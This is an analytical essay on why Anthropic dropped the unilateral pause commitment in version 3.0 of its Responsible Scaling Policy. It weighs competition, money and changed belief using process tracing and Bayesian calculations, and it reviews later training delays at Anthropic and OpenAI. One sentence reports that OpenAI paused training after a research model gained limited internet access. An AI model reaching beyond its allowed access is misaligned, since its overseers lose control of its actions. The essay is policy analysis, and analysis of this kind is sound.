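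Anthropic also kept an officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for reporting violations and a yearly outside check on whether the company follows its procedures. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve the risk report if a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous.

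Anthropic gave no reason for removing radiological and nuclear weapons or the references to cyberattacks. Williams and Freund guess that the company no longer considers them likely to cause a catastrophe.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic explained the change by comparing what it had hoped for in 2023 with what happened. It had hoped the RSP would force its own teams to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and would encourage rivals to write similar policies. Both partly happened. The company built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments and other labs to act, but that mostly didn't happen.

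Anthropic argued that three problems together had made its old policy unworkable: a "zone of ambiguity" in its test results, slow government action, and safeguards that no lab could achieve alone. To illustrate how demanding those safeguards were, it cited a report in which the research organization RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

In the policy, the company puts more weight on rivals. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Kaplan made the same argument when he told *TIME* that competitors were "blazing ahead", though he denied that the company was making a U-turn, as Mowshowitz reports.

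Karnofsky mainly argues that the old policy pressured staff to find that models had not crossed its thresholds. Under the new policy, Anthropic can report that the risk is high without having to stop, which he expects will make candid reports easier to write. Critics object precisely because the change also removes much of the reason to fear such a finding.

Most of these reasons are beliefs about competition, so competition and changed belief overlap as explanations. If Anthropic's leaders sincerely think a pause would let less careful developers take the lead, then competition caused the belief, which caused the change. Testing their sincerity can't separate the two explanations, but it can help show whether the leaders were mainly assessing a pause's effects on the world or on the company.

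Sincere belief and commercial motive can be hard to tell apart. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. People who think the world is safer with their company in the lead can pursue revenue with a clear conscience.

Six questions are useful here:

- Did anyone hold the new beliefs on record before the change?
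- Does the lab name new evidence that has a date and that others can check?
- Does it apply its reasoning where the result is inconvenient?
- Do people with less to gain reach the same view?
- Does the lab also change its mind when that costs it something?
- Does it tighten the policy again when the pressure eases?

### Whose belief, and since when

Karnofsky passes the first test easily. In his earlier writing on such policies, he suggested an escape clause for when a less careful developer was close to building a more capable model. In an interview before the revision, he said that a promise to pause regardless of what others did had never been the purpose, and that Anthropic needed to drop some of its unilateral commitments.

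But he also says he never thought unilateral commitments were a good idea, so he did not change his mind on this point, though others at the company did. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose remarks Mowshowitz collected, described something like grief for the spirit of the first version, which he now considers a bad way to set safety policy. We know much less about when Amodei or the board reached that view, and the change depended on their approval.

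The escape clauses in the first two versions give the company some support, since they show that it always thought rivals mattered, though not that it thought pausing alone was pointless. As Mowshowitz points out, the clause in the second version applied only if another developer had reached a threshold first or was about to. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. Version 3.0 allows Anthropic to cross the threshold first.

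Thomas also gave the most useful dates. Staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 by January 2025, and drafts close to the final text for at least three months before its release. Mowshowitz separately confirmed that the board approved the changes only "very recently". The reasons had circulated among staff for about thirteen months before the public heard them, which supports Karnofsky's account of a long internal push.

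Anthropic also published two revisions during those thirteen months and kept the promise to pause training in both. An employee's draft is not a company decision, and large organizations often keep a policy in force while they debate replacing it. Still, outsiders kept relying on a promise that the people responsible for it were working to remove.

### Whether the evidence was new

Ambiguous tests are a fairly well documented problem. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, agreed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. The laboratory trial that Anthropic cited was weaker support, because its results were still to come when the company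 changed the policy and nobody outside could check them.

Anthropic says it recognized from the start that some of the strictest safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. It later stopped expecting governments to help. Anyone can check that Congress passed no law to provide that help, but Karnofsky said this disappointment wasn't recent, so it can't explain a change of mind in early 2026.

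Of the reasons given, the pressure on risk assessments would best justify dropping the commitment instead of repairing it, but it is also the hardest to check because the evidence is the word of people who worked there. Karnofsky's account is detailed and not especially flattering to his employer, which makes it more credible. An outside reviewer with access to old drafts of the assessments could test it by checking whether findings became more reassuring as the drafts moved up the company.

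Anthropic therefore had decent evidence that fixed thresholds work badly as triggers. That evidence supports replacing the thresholds, but doesn't by itself support a policy that lets the company go ahead more easily. For that step, Anthropic relied on its argument about rivals.

### Whether Anthropic follows its own argument

A lab that believes the central problem is that no lab can slow down alone should push hard for rules that bind every lab. Williams and Freund made this point soon after the change and judged that Anthropic was doing less to get such rules than its own reasoning implied it should, though they took the difficult politics into account.

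Anthropic's record has since improved, but unevenly. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the company's earlier policy proposals were not enough. The next month, 1,386 employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. In September Amodei called for governments and industry to control the pace together.

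In October, a bill drafted by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger in some ways than the main proposal before Congress and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A lab that wanted binding rules above all would presumably have drafted a bill its natural allies could support.

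In November, Amodei went further and proposed that the government should be able to block both commercial releases and the training of frontier models inside companies. The collective action argument implies such a power, which would considerably limit Anthropic's freedom. He made the proposal nine months after Anthropic gave up its own commitment. That is better evidence than no proposal, but weaker than a proposal made before the company relaxed its own rule.

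The argument also explains only part of what Anthropic did. It explains why a lab would refuse to promise a long pause alone, but not why it would refuse promises that are easy to keep and that no rival could exploit. Williams and Freund suggest two such promises, neither of which Anthropic made: a minimum number of staff for the safety goals in the Roadmap, and a board vote before the release of any model above a certain capability.

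The argument also doesn't apply equally to every competitor, because a lab that is ahead has more room to slow down. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race by September. The new policy promises a delay when Anthropic is in the lead, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and labs rarely know that much about each other.

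### The case against sincerity

The critics' best evidence is what Anthropic's staff said while the old policy was in force. Oliver Habryka, the commenter mentioned earlier who heard more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers debate. He says employees described the policy as tying them to a mast and said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Semafor reports that in February 2026 a board member said Anthropic wanted to avoid being tied to a mast.

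Some staff defended the policy aggressively. When a critic complained that the first version did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. After the revision, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy set clear conditions, not that they would never change. Habryka objects that a company that can change the conditions whenever it likes has not committed to pausing when they are met.

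Anthropic benefited from the promise without ever having to keep it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said staff used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to binding rules. He thought it plausible that it had also helped to raise money. Thomas thought staff had probably used it to dismiss critics, and agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting. He disputed that it had been meant to hold off regulation, and declined to discuss fundraising except to say that the company's first round came before the RSP.

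Many people, including Mowshowitz, had also understood from Anthropic earlier that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. When it later did, they were told that nobody had promised otherwise. One critic recalled hearing this assurance offered in 2022 as a reason to worry less, and then hearing about the RSP after the assurance had lapsed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of the labs, said that AI companies abandon expensive safety promises as soon as they have to pay for them. The only exception he could recall was Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board, though in Yudkowsky's view Google then broke its promises about the board.

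Finally, the staff who gave these assurances became rich. Habryka estimates that they are worth at least tens of millions of dollars each, and often billions. He doubts that anyone deceived them about the policy, because they wrote it.

There is a serious case for doubting Anthropic's claim that it changed its mind. The company gained trust, employees and time from a promise, discussed removing it for a year without telling the public, and dropped it before it required any sacrifice. The people who gained most from dropping it then said that safety required this. All of this can be explained without a sincere change of mind.

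Thomas, who defends Anthropic, conceded that the company's early language and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were. He called this poor judgment and counted himself among those responsible. People maintaining a pretext don't usually volunteer that. Karnofsky, another defender, said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom, though Habryka's recollections and Hubinger's comment supply some.

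The timing of the announcement also supports Anthropic's claim. The company dropped the commitment before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word, and it drew hostile headlines for doing so. Mowshowitz thinks the company broke important promises, but he still considers it more honest to announce the change in advance than to make it just before a dangerous release. Two days later, the same leaders, who still held the same shares, refused the Pentagon's terms.

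The critics have good grounds for saying that Anthropic let people rely on a promise it did not treat as binding, but weaker grounds for saying that its reasons were a pretext. A company can make a promise sincerely and give it up sincerely, and the public would see much the same broken promise as if the company had been insincere. Whether the company was sincere matters for explaining why it gave up the last commitment, but hardly matters for deciding whether to trust the next one.

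Kaplan's denial of a U-turn weakens the defense more than it helps. If the policy was always conditional on rivals, the company did not change its mind, and its staff misdescribed the policy for two years. If the policy was a real commitment, the company did make a U-turn. Thomas accepts something close to the second account, which is more believable.

### What people with less to gain concluded

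Several outsiders accept much of Anthropic's reasoning. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first, mainly because they thought the company had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. After studying the change, they largely agreed with Anthropic's justification. They had already doubted that the company would pause, and preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow.

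Habryka's agreement is stronger evidence because he is so critical. He called the old RSP obviously unworkable given what Anthropic was trying to do, and said abandoning it was right. He would like Anthropic to stop building larger models and campaign for a pause. But he thought stopping because of the RSP would look as if the company had sabotaged itself and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

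These people accept that a lab determined to stay at the frontier could not keep the old promise, but not all of them accept that a lab should be determined to stay there. Painter liked the new emphasis on public risk reports but worried about what he called a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

Their agreement makes it more believable that a reasonable person could reach Anthropic's view without owning its shares. It is weak evidence of how Anthropic's leaders reached that view, since they could have accepted a good argument because it was convenient.

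### Caution that costs something

A lab that only finds reasons to relax its policies is probably not just following the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026, which is a chance to test whether evidence also moves labs toward more caution.

OpenAI acted first. According to Axios, it announced on 18 August that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This pause covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models.

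Anthropic's shift began with Amodei's essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) says he had become convinced over the previous few months that labs had to slow the improvement of their models, because progress had been drastically fast since about the summer. This is a clearer statement of new evidence than the company offered in February. But publishing an essay does not delay anything, and Karpf pointed out that the call to slow down came from the leading company as it prepared to sell shares. A leader may gain if all labs slow down together.

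The costlier steps came on 30 November, twelve days after Anthropic priced its shares. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

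As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help build more capable ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with a similar but longer waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

#### How much the delays achieve

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled these steps in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The group estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

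The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress. Lifland expects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might buy an extra year or two.

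Critics found the offer inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the November version to slowing it from 90 to 85.

The two to three days measure how much the delay helps the world, but testing the lab's sincerity requires estimating how much the delay costs the lab. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, so six weeks of its entire capacity would be worth about $4.6 billion. The real cost is probably far lower, because the delayed training would have used only part of that capacity and the company can use the chips for other work. Moving more than 100 people away from building models may cost more in the end.

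Investors did not seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's price is hard to interpret, especially as rumors of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had spread that weekend. But the rise counts against the idea that investors will punish any lab that slows down.

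Anthropic also claims earlier sacrifices. In October, Amodei said the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control (Constantin, 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*). Four months is a long time in this industry, but outsiders have no good estimate of how much revenue Anthropic gave up, and a company may also hold back a model because of cost or liability.

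#### What each explanation predicted

The steps of late 2026 are more useful if we ask what each explanation of the February change would have led us to expect.

| Explanation | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Need for money | No costly delay before the share sale, and more freedom afterward | Anthropic announced the delay twelve days after pricing its shares |
| Competition | No delay long enough to lose ground, unless rivals slow down too | The delay was short, other research continued, and OpenAI had already paused twice |
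| Changed belief | A delay when leaders think the evidence calls for one, without a fixed trigger | Amodei had argued for slowing down since September, and no incident forced the decision |
| Concern for reputation | Visible, inexpensive steps while criticism is loud | More than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's offices that month |

The episode is consistent with every explanation, so it should not change anyone's view much. The timing is weaker evidence for the financial explanation than it first appears, because Anthropic had planned to start this training run in November and had little occasion to announce a delay much earlier. The company could have decided on the delay before the sale and waited to announce it, but only its internal records would show that.

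OpenAI's pause in September is harder to reconcile with a strong version of the financial explanation. The company stopped training its most capable models for eleven days while it was trying to raise $30 billion. But an investor might well prefer a lab that brings a security problem under control, because a short delay does far less damage than a disaster.

The episode rules out the extreme view that a frontier lab will never slow down by itself. It leaves open whether a lab would accept a delay long enough to lose its position, which the old pause commitment could have required. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week slowdown with most research continuing probably doesn't meet that condition.

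### Whether the policy tightens again

If a lab loosened a policy because of pressure from rivals or investors, it should be willing to tighten the policy once the pressure eases. Karnofsky wrote in February that a future version might strengthen the commitments that depend on competitors, if the old problems had mostly gone away. Outsiders can check whether that happens.

So far the signs are mixed. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews. It has since begun working with evaluators who have roughly the access of an employee, and it did so without waiting for its rivals. These measures let other people see more of what the company does, but they don't require it to stop. Amodei described the November measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalize over time.

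Financial pressure has eased since the share sale, at least for now, but competition has not. If Anthropic writes the waiting period into its RSP and lengthens it during 2027, money will look like a more important reason for the original change. Competition will look more important if Anthropic keeps the wait at 14 days and cites its rivals.

Outsiders can make an earlier check in January. Amodei said the training delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. An extension would set Anthropic back more than the first six weeks, especially if a competitor released a stronger model in the meantime. If Anthropic instead started training on schedule, outsiders would need to see its progress to tell whether it had finished the safety work or was no longer willing to wait.

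A law that bound every frontier lab would be the most revealing test. It would remove Anthropic's main stated reason for not promising to pause, so if the company meant what it said in February, it should accept a strict requirement. If it had mainly been protecting its revenue, it would still have computing bills to pay and would probably look for exemptions.

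## Combining the evidence into a verdict

The funding dates, the behavior of self-financed labs and the author's earlier statements each fit more than one explanation of why Anthropic published version 3.0 of its RSP, and they don't all favor the same one. Political scientists face this problem when they explain why a government passed a particular reform, because the event happened only once. Many of them use process tracing, which compares explanations of a single case by how well each accounts for the detailed evidence from inside it.

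### Four tests

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests for judging an explanation against evidence. They differ in whether the explanation must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

- A straw in the wind does neither. Anthropic published RSP 3.0 twelve days after its Series G funding round, which makes money slightly more plausible as the cause and proves nothing.
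- An explanation has to pass a hoop test to stay under consideration, but passing doesn't confirm it. For example, a cause has to come before the decision. The Pentagon's ultimatum fails this test as a cause of RSP 3.0, because the text was nearly finished months earlier.
- A smoking gun strongly confirms an explanation, but its absence does little harm. SoftBank's disclosure that it could halve its $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not restructure is a smoking gun for investors' influence on OpenAI's structure. Nobody has published anything comparable about a safety framework.
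- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Board minutes might do this if they recorded that the directors had rejected a change on its merits, then approved it because an investor insisted.

Collier notes that single tests of the last kind are rare, but several weaker tests together can have the same effect. In his running example, the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", Holmes rules out two suspects in a horse trainer's death and concludes that the horse kicked him, although most of the direct evidence against the horse is weak. Elimination works in the story because only one suspect struck the blow. It is less conclusive for a lab, because ruling out investors' influence would still leave competition and changed belief, which can act together.

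The four tests can also be written as probabilities. The numbers below are invented, and the last two columns assume the reader starts 50% confident in the explanation.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is true | If it is false | Confidence after finding it | After looking and not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
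| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |

In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) would drop the names of the four tests, because evidence varies by degree and the likelihood ratio already measures its strength. They point to a published example of a smoking gun in which the evidence had a 20% chance of appearing if the hypothesis was true and a 5% chance if it was false. That ratio of 4 would raise a reader's confidence in the hypothesis only from 50% to 80%.

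Collier also warns against applying the categories rigidly, because the same clue can be strong or weak depending on what the investigator already knows. For example, a letter in which an investor asked Anthropic about its pause commitment would be strong evidence if investors rarely asked about safety policies, but weak evidence if the investor sent every company the same questionnaire.

### What to expect under each explanation

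Fairfield and Charman compare each explanation with named rivals. Money, for example, is compared with competition and with changed beliefs separately. If the two were grouped as "something other than money", it would be unclear how well the evidence fits, because the same evidence might be likely if competition was the cause and unlikely if changed beliefs were. The table compares the named explanations for a lab that depends on outside investors.

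| Observation | If money was the main driver | If competition was | If changed belief was |
|---|---|---|---|
| What self-financed labs do | They keep similar commitments more often | They loosen theirs too | They loosen theirs if their leaders accept the same evidence or argument |
| When the lab decides | While it is seeking money or expects to | After a rival's advance, or before a release the old rule would delay | After a new finding or argument, whatever its finances |
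| What the policy's authors said earlier | Nothing in particular | That the lab was falling behind | The same case, made before it was convenient |
| Which commitments the lab drops | Those that could interrupt its growth | Those that cost it time, customers or researchers | Those its leaders think useless, even cheap ones |
| What the lab adds | Inexpensive measures that reassure investors | Promises that apply only if rivals act too | Measures that fix the faults it found in the old policy |
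| What internal papers discuss | Funding terms and cash forecasts | Rivals' models and release dates | Test results and flaws in the policy |

Some rows separate the explanations better than others. A long pause would interrupt a lab's growth and lose it customers, so when a lab drops a commitment to pause, we learn little about whether money or competition was responsible. Self-financed labs and internal papers are more useful for telling the two apart.

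Evidence can also come from side effects. In "Silver Blaze", the trainer had lamed some sheep while practicing the injury he meant to inflict on the horse. The lame sheep had no part in the trainer's death, but they support Holmes's account of what he was doing. Karnofsky's account of the RSP implies a side effect too. If the old policy was pushing staff toward reassuring findings, Anthropic's risk assessments should have become franker once the policy changed. In November 2026 the company warned investors that it might "imminently" reach its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which is consistent with greater frankness. But its models had also improved a great deal since February, so the warning is only weak evidence for Karnofsky's account.

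### A calculation for RSP 3.0

The calculation below shows how to combine three pieces of evidence to estimate what mainly drove Anthropic to drop its pause commitment. The main driver is the factor whose absence would have most increased the chance of Anthropic keeping the commitment. Every probability is a judgment, because nobody has measured how often labs behave in these ways.

Money, competition and changed beliefs each start with a probability of one in three. The next three rows give the probability of each observation if a given explanation is true.

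| | Money | Competition | Changed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Self-financed labs also retreated | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Anthropic published after a round had closed | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The policy's author had earlier made the same case | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Product of the three | 0.036 | 0.128 | 0.160 |
| Result | 11% | 40% | 49% |

Competition affects every frontier lab, so if it was the main driver, we would expect self-financed labs to weaken their commitments too, as they did. If the main driver was Anthropic's need for money, those labs would have needed some other reason to weaken theirs, or might have copied Anthropic. The order of the funding round and the new policy counts slightly against money, for the reason given earlier. Karnofsky's earlier statements are what we would expect if belief was the main driver, since a lab giving in to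 pressure could have had someone with no such record write the policy.

To get the results, multiply the three numbers in each column and divide each product by the sum of all three, 0.324. (The starting probabilities cancel out because they are equal.)

Changed belief is only slightly more likely than competition, at odds of exactly 5 to 4. Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, as decisive. The statistician I. J. Good thought that people could not reliably judge differences smaller than one decibel, or odds of about 5 to 4. Someone who gave the last observation a probability of 0.64 instead of 0.8 under changed belief would find the two explanations equally likely.

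The lead over money is larger, at 6.5 decibels, but still far from decisive. It also depends on the starting probabilities. A reader who began 60% confident that money was the main driver, and split the rest equally among the other explanations, would end up 27% confident in money.

The three observations are only part of the evidence. Amodei's July 2025 message about Gulf investors showed that Anthropic's leaders had let the need for capital override a principle in another decision. If we give that message probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 under money, competition and belief, money rises to 16% and the other two tie at 42%. Anyone who adds the message should also add evidence against the money explanation, such as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms.

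The best reason to use numbers with inputs this uncertain is that people who explain a single case have to make these judgments anyway, and the calculation makes them visible. Bennett (2022) passes on this argument in *A Seminal Achievement*. Two people who disagree about RSP 3.0 can find the row where they differ. Fairfield and Charman also see this as a main use of the method, but they warn that the numbers involve a good deal of arbitrariness.

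### When one piece of evidence depends on another

The last observation in the calculation depends on the assumption that Anthropic did not choose Karnofsky for his views on pausing. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he began advising the company heavily about a year after it adopted the first RSP, joined full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and first pushed for the new version that February. Drake Thomas says staff could already read early discussion of something similar by January. If both dates are right, the idea was circulating inside the company before Karnofsky began pushing for it.

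That leaves room for the possibility that Anthropic hired or promoted someone who already agreed with where it wanted to go. There is no public evidence that it did, and Karnofsky's earlier work on such policies is reason enough to hire him. But suppose it did. The author would then have a suitable record whatever had made the company want the change, so the record would say nothing about the cause. The observation gets 0.5 in every column, and the results change:

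| | Money | Competition | Changed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's record counts as evidence | 11% | 40% | 49% |
| Company chose the author for that record | 19% | 50% | 31% |

Competition is now the leading explanation, although the facts about Karnofsky's views are the same. Any equal numbers would give the same result, because only the ratios between the columns matter. A reader who thinks there is an even chance that Anthropic chose him for his views should average the two sets of probabilities for that row, which gives 15%, 45% and 40%.

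The general rule is to ask how probable each new observation is given the explanation and everything already counted. For two observations A and B and an explanation H,

P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | A and H)

Fairfield and Charman give the example of an informant who tells a researcher the same story that a newspaper printed seven months earlier. The informant may have read the newspaper, so the second account adds less than it seems to. The same caution applies to Karnofsky's post and Anthropic's announcement of RSP 3.0. Karnofsky led the work on the new policy, so it isn't surprising that both accounts criticize the old policy for similar reasons.

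How much the observations depend on each other can also differ between explanations. A lab under commercial pressure has more reason to pick an author with convenient views than one without it. If someone found evidence that Anthropic had chosen Karnofsky because his views were convenient, it would cancel the last observation and count somewhat in favor of money or competition.

### Adding political pressure or a joint cause

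If you add a new explanation, Fairfield and Charman advise starting again with new initial probabilities for the whole list, rather than just taking a few percentage points from the existing explanations. With political pressure added, each of the four explanations starts at 25%.

Suppose political pressure means demands from the Pentagon, and we give the three observations probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 under that explanation. Political pressure then has a probability of 16%. However, the new RSP did not change the military restrictions that officials wanted Anthropic to lift. This fact could not help us choose between money, competition and belief because it is about equally likely under all three, say 0.8. It is much less likely under political pressure, say 0.1, so including it reduces the probability of that explanation to 2%.

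This doesn't rule out politics in the wider sense. Anthropic blamed a lack of regulation, which affects every lab and didn't depend on anyone making a threat. That is a separate explanation, so it needs its own column.

Joint causes need more care because the calculation only works if the explanations exclude one another. Fairfield and Charman solve this by separating explanations according to how much each motive contributed. For presidents who broke their promises on trade policy, they distinguish five possibilities, ranging from almost entirely a wish to serve voters to almost entirely a wish for personal gain, with three mixtures in between. For RSP 3.0, one mixture is that competition and changed beliefs were both necessary. Each of the original three explanations then has to mean that its factor was almost entirely responsible.

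Karnofsky's post gives good reason to include this mixture. He wanted the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", and thought a company that gave business needs almost no weight would not be competitive. He also thought a pause by Anthropic would probably help its rivals raise money and recruit. So his belief that the old policy was mistaken was based partly on beliefs about competition and money.

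If we give the mixture probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7, it is the most likely explanation at 38%, ahead of belief alone at 31% and competition alone at 25%. However, a vague mixture can fit almost anything, so we should attach predictions that could fail. If both competition and changed beliefs were needed, Anthropic should restore a pause commitment either when its rivals fall far behind or when its leaders come to think such commitments work. If it didn't restore one in those circumstances, the mixture would be wrong.

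The number of explanations on the list also affects the verdict. Splitting competition into "competition for customers" and "competition for researchers", then giving all four explanations equal starting probabilities, would raise competition's total from a third to a half without any new evidence.

### Common errors

A cause chosen after the fact often fits any outcome. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares Anthropic's policy with its valuation. By its account, the commitment existed when the company was worth $4 billion, was still in place at $183 billion and was gone at $380 billion. The article doesn't claim that the rising valuation caused the change, which is sensible. Anthropic's valuation rose with every round listed for 2025 and 2026, so it would have been at or near a record whenever the company dropped the commitment. Anthropic had also first loosened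 the commitment in October 2024, long before it was worth $183 billion. A good check on a theory like this is to ask which date would have counted against it.

Readers can easily count one source several times. Semafor, Futurism and Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* all quote Kaplan's remark about competitors "blazing ahead", which they all took from one interview with *TIME*. Using the invented numbers given earlier for such remarks, counting it once should raise a reader's confidence that competition was the reason from 50% to 62%. Counting it three times would raise it to 80%. Identical quotations are the usual sign of this mistake.

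Some accounts of a reversal treat the company's stated reason as the cause. Futurism reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". This shows that he said it to a reporter, but not that it is true or that it influenced the board. To keep these claims separate, Fairfield and Charman recommend naming the source when stating the evidence, then asking how likely the source would be to say the same thing under each explanation. If an account could have come from the company's own announcement, its author has probably skipped that step.

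A list of only the weakenings makes a lab look more consistent than it was. Williams and Freund point out that RSP 3.0 also committed Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at similar cost. Anthropic added regular risk reports too, which could embarrass a company planning to sell shares. Neither addition makes up for the lost pause commitment, but an explanation of the revision should cover both.

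Finally, people often treat the causes as exclusive when they aren't. For example, someone might offer proof that Karnofsky was sincere as proof that money played no part, or the reverse. In a 2019 addendum, Collier acknowledged that his original article considered only mutually exclusive explanations, and he recommended later work on other relationships between them. This matters for labs because several causes can be present at once, as in the patterns of necessity and overdetermination described earlier.

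### How to word a verdict

A verdict should say which decision it covers, how confident its author is and which assumption could change it. For RSP 3.0, it might read as follows:

Anthropic probably dropped its pause commitment in February 2026 mainly because of competition or because its leaders had come to think the policy was a mistake, but the public evidence does not show which. The need for money is less likely to have been the main reason (about 10–20%, if all three explanations start out equally likely), though it may well have contributed. Whether competition or changed beliefs is the more likely main reason depends on whether the company chose the policy's author because of his views.

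The 10–20% is the probability that money was the main driver, not money's share of the blame. The probability that money played some part is much higher, so a headline such as "money had little to do with it" would misstate the result.

The range also depends on equal starting probabilities. The reader who began 60% confident in money would end at 41% if Anthropic chose Karnofsky for his views, which would make money the most likely explanation. A report can avoid this dependence by giving only the strength of the evidence and letting readers supply their own starting probabilities. The three observations together are about three and a half times as likely under competition as under money if the author's record counts, and a little under three times as likely if it doesn't.

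Two people can both say "probably" and still disagree widely about how likely something is, so the word should come with a rough percentage, given to one significant figure at most.

### The records that would help most

Board papers would help most with RSP 3.0. Amodei and the board approved the policy unanimously, so the directors presumably received a document explaining it. The most useful parts would be the alternatives they considered and any estimate of what the company would lose by pausing. An estimate in revenue would suggest a financial motive, while one in months of lead over OpenAI would suggest competition.

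Dated drafts would show when the pause commitment disappeared and which reasons came first. If the first draft, from early 2025, already lacked the commitment, the Series G funding round a year later could not have prompted its removal, though the Series E round of March 2025 might have. If the argument about rivals appeared only in the last drafts, it would look more like a justification than a cause. Anthropic does not list a redline for version 3.0, and a redline would compare only the published texts, not the drafts between them.

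The terms of the private funding rounds could provide strong evidence of investor pressure, such as a right to object to long delays in training. The lack of public evidence of such demands means little at present because outsiders have seen so few of the contracts. If a reviewer read all of them and found nothing, that would be strong evidence against an explicit demand, but much weaker evidence against the possibility that Anthropic's leaders guessed what investors wanted.

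Reasons written before a decision are the best test of changed belief. Karnofsky says he has a private document on the circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, and that he may turn it into a public piece. If he published it, or gave a dated copy to an outside reviewer, others could check whether the company paused when those circumstances arose. Directors could also each write down their reasons before a vote. Karnofsky says that people at Anthropic tell different stories about what changed, so a single official explanation probably leaves some of them out.

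Anthropic's new risk reports will cover competition better than money. If the company goes ahead with a high-risk system, its report has to discuss how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what the company did to encourage regulation. Karnofsky mentions no similar requirement to discuss finances. The report can therefore be expected to discuss competitors whatever the company's actual reason for going ahead.

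### Coming natural tests

Anthropic's share sale and OpenAI's planned one can be used to test whether money is why the labs weaken their commitments, as described earlier. If Anthropic stops loosening its policies first and OpenAI does the same after its own sale, competition and new evidence about risk would not explain that order well, because they affect both labs at once.

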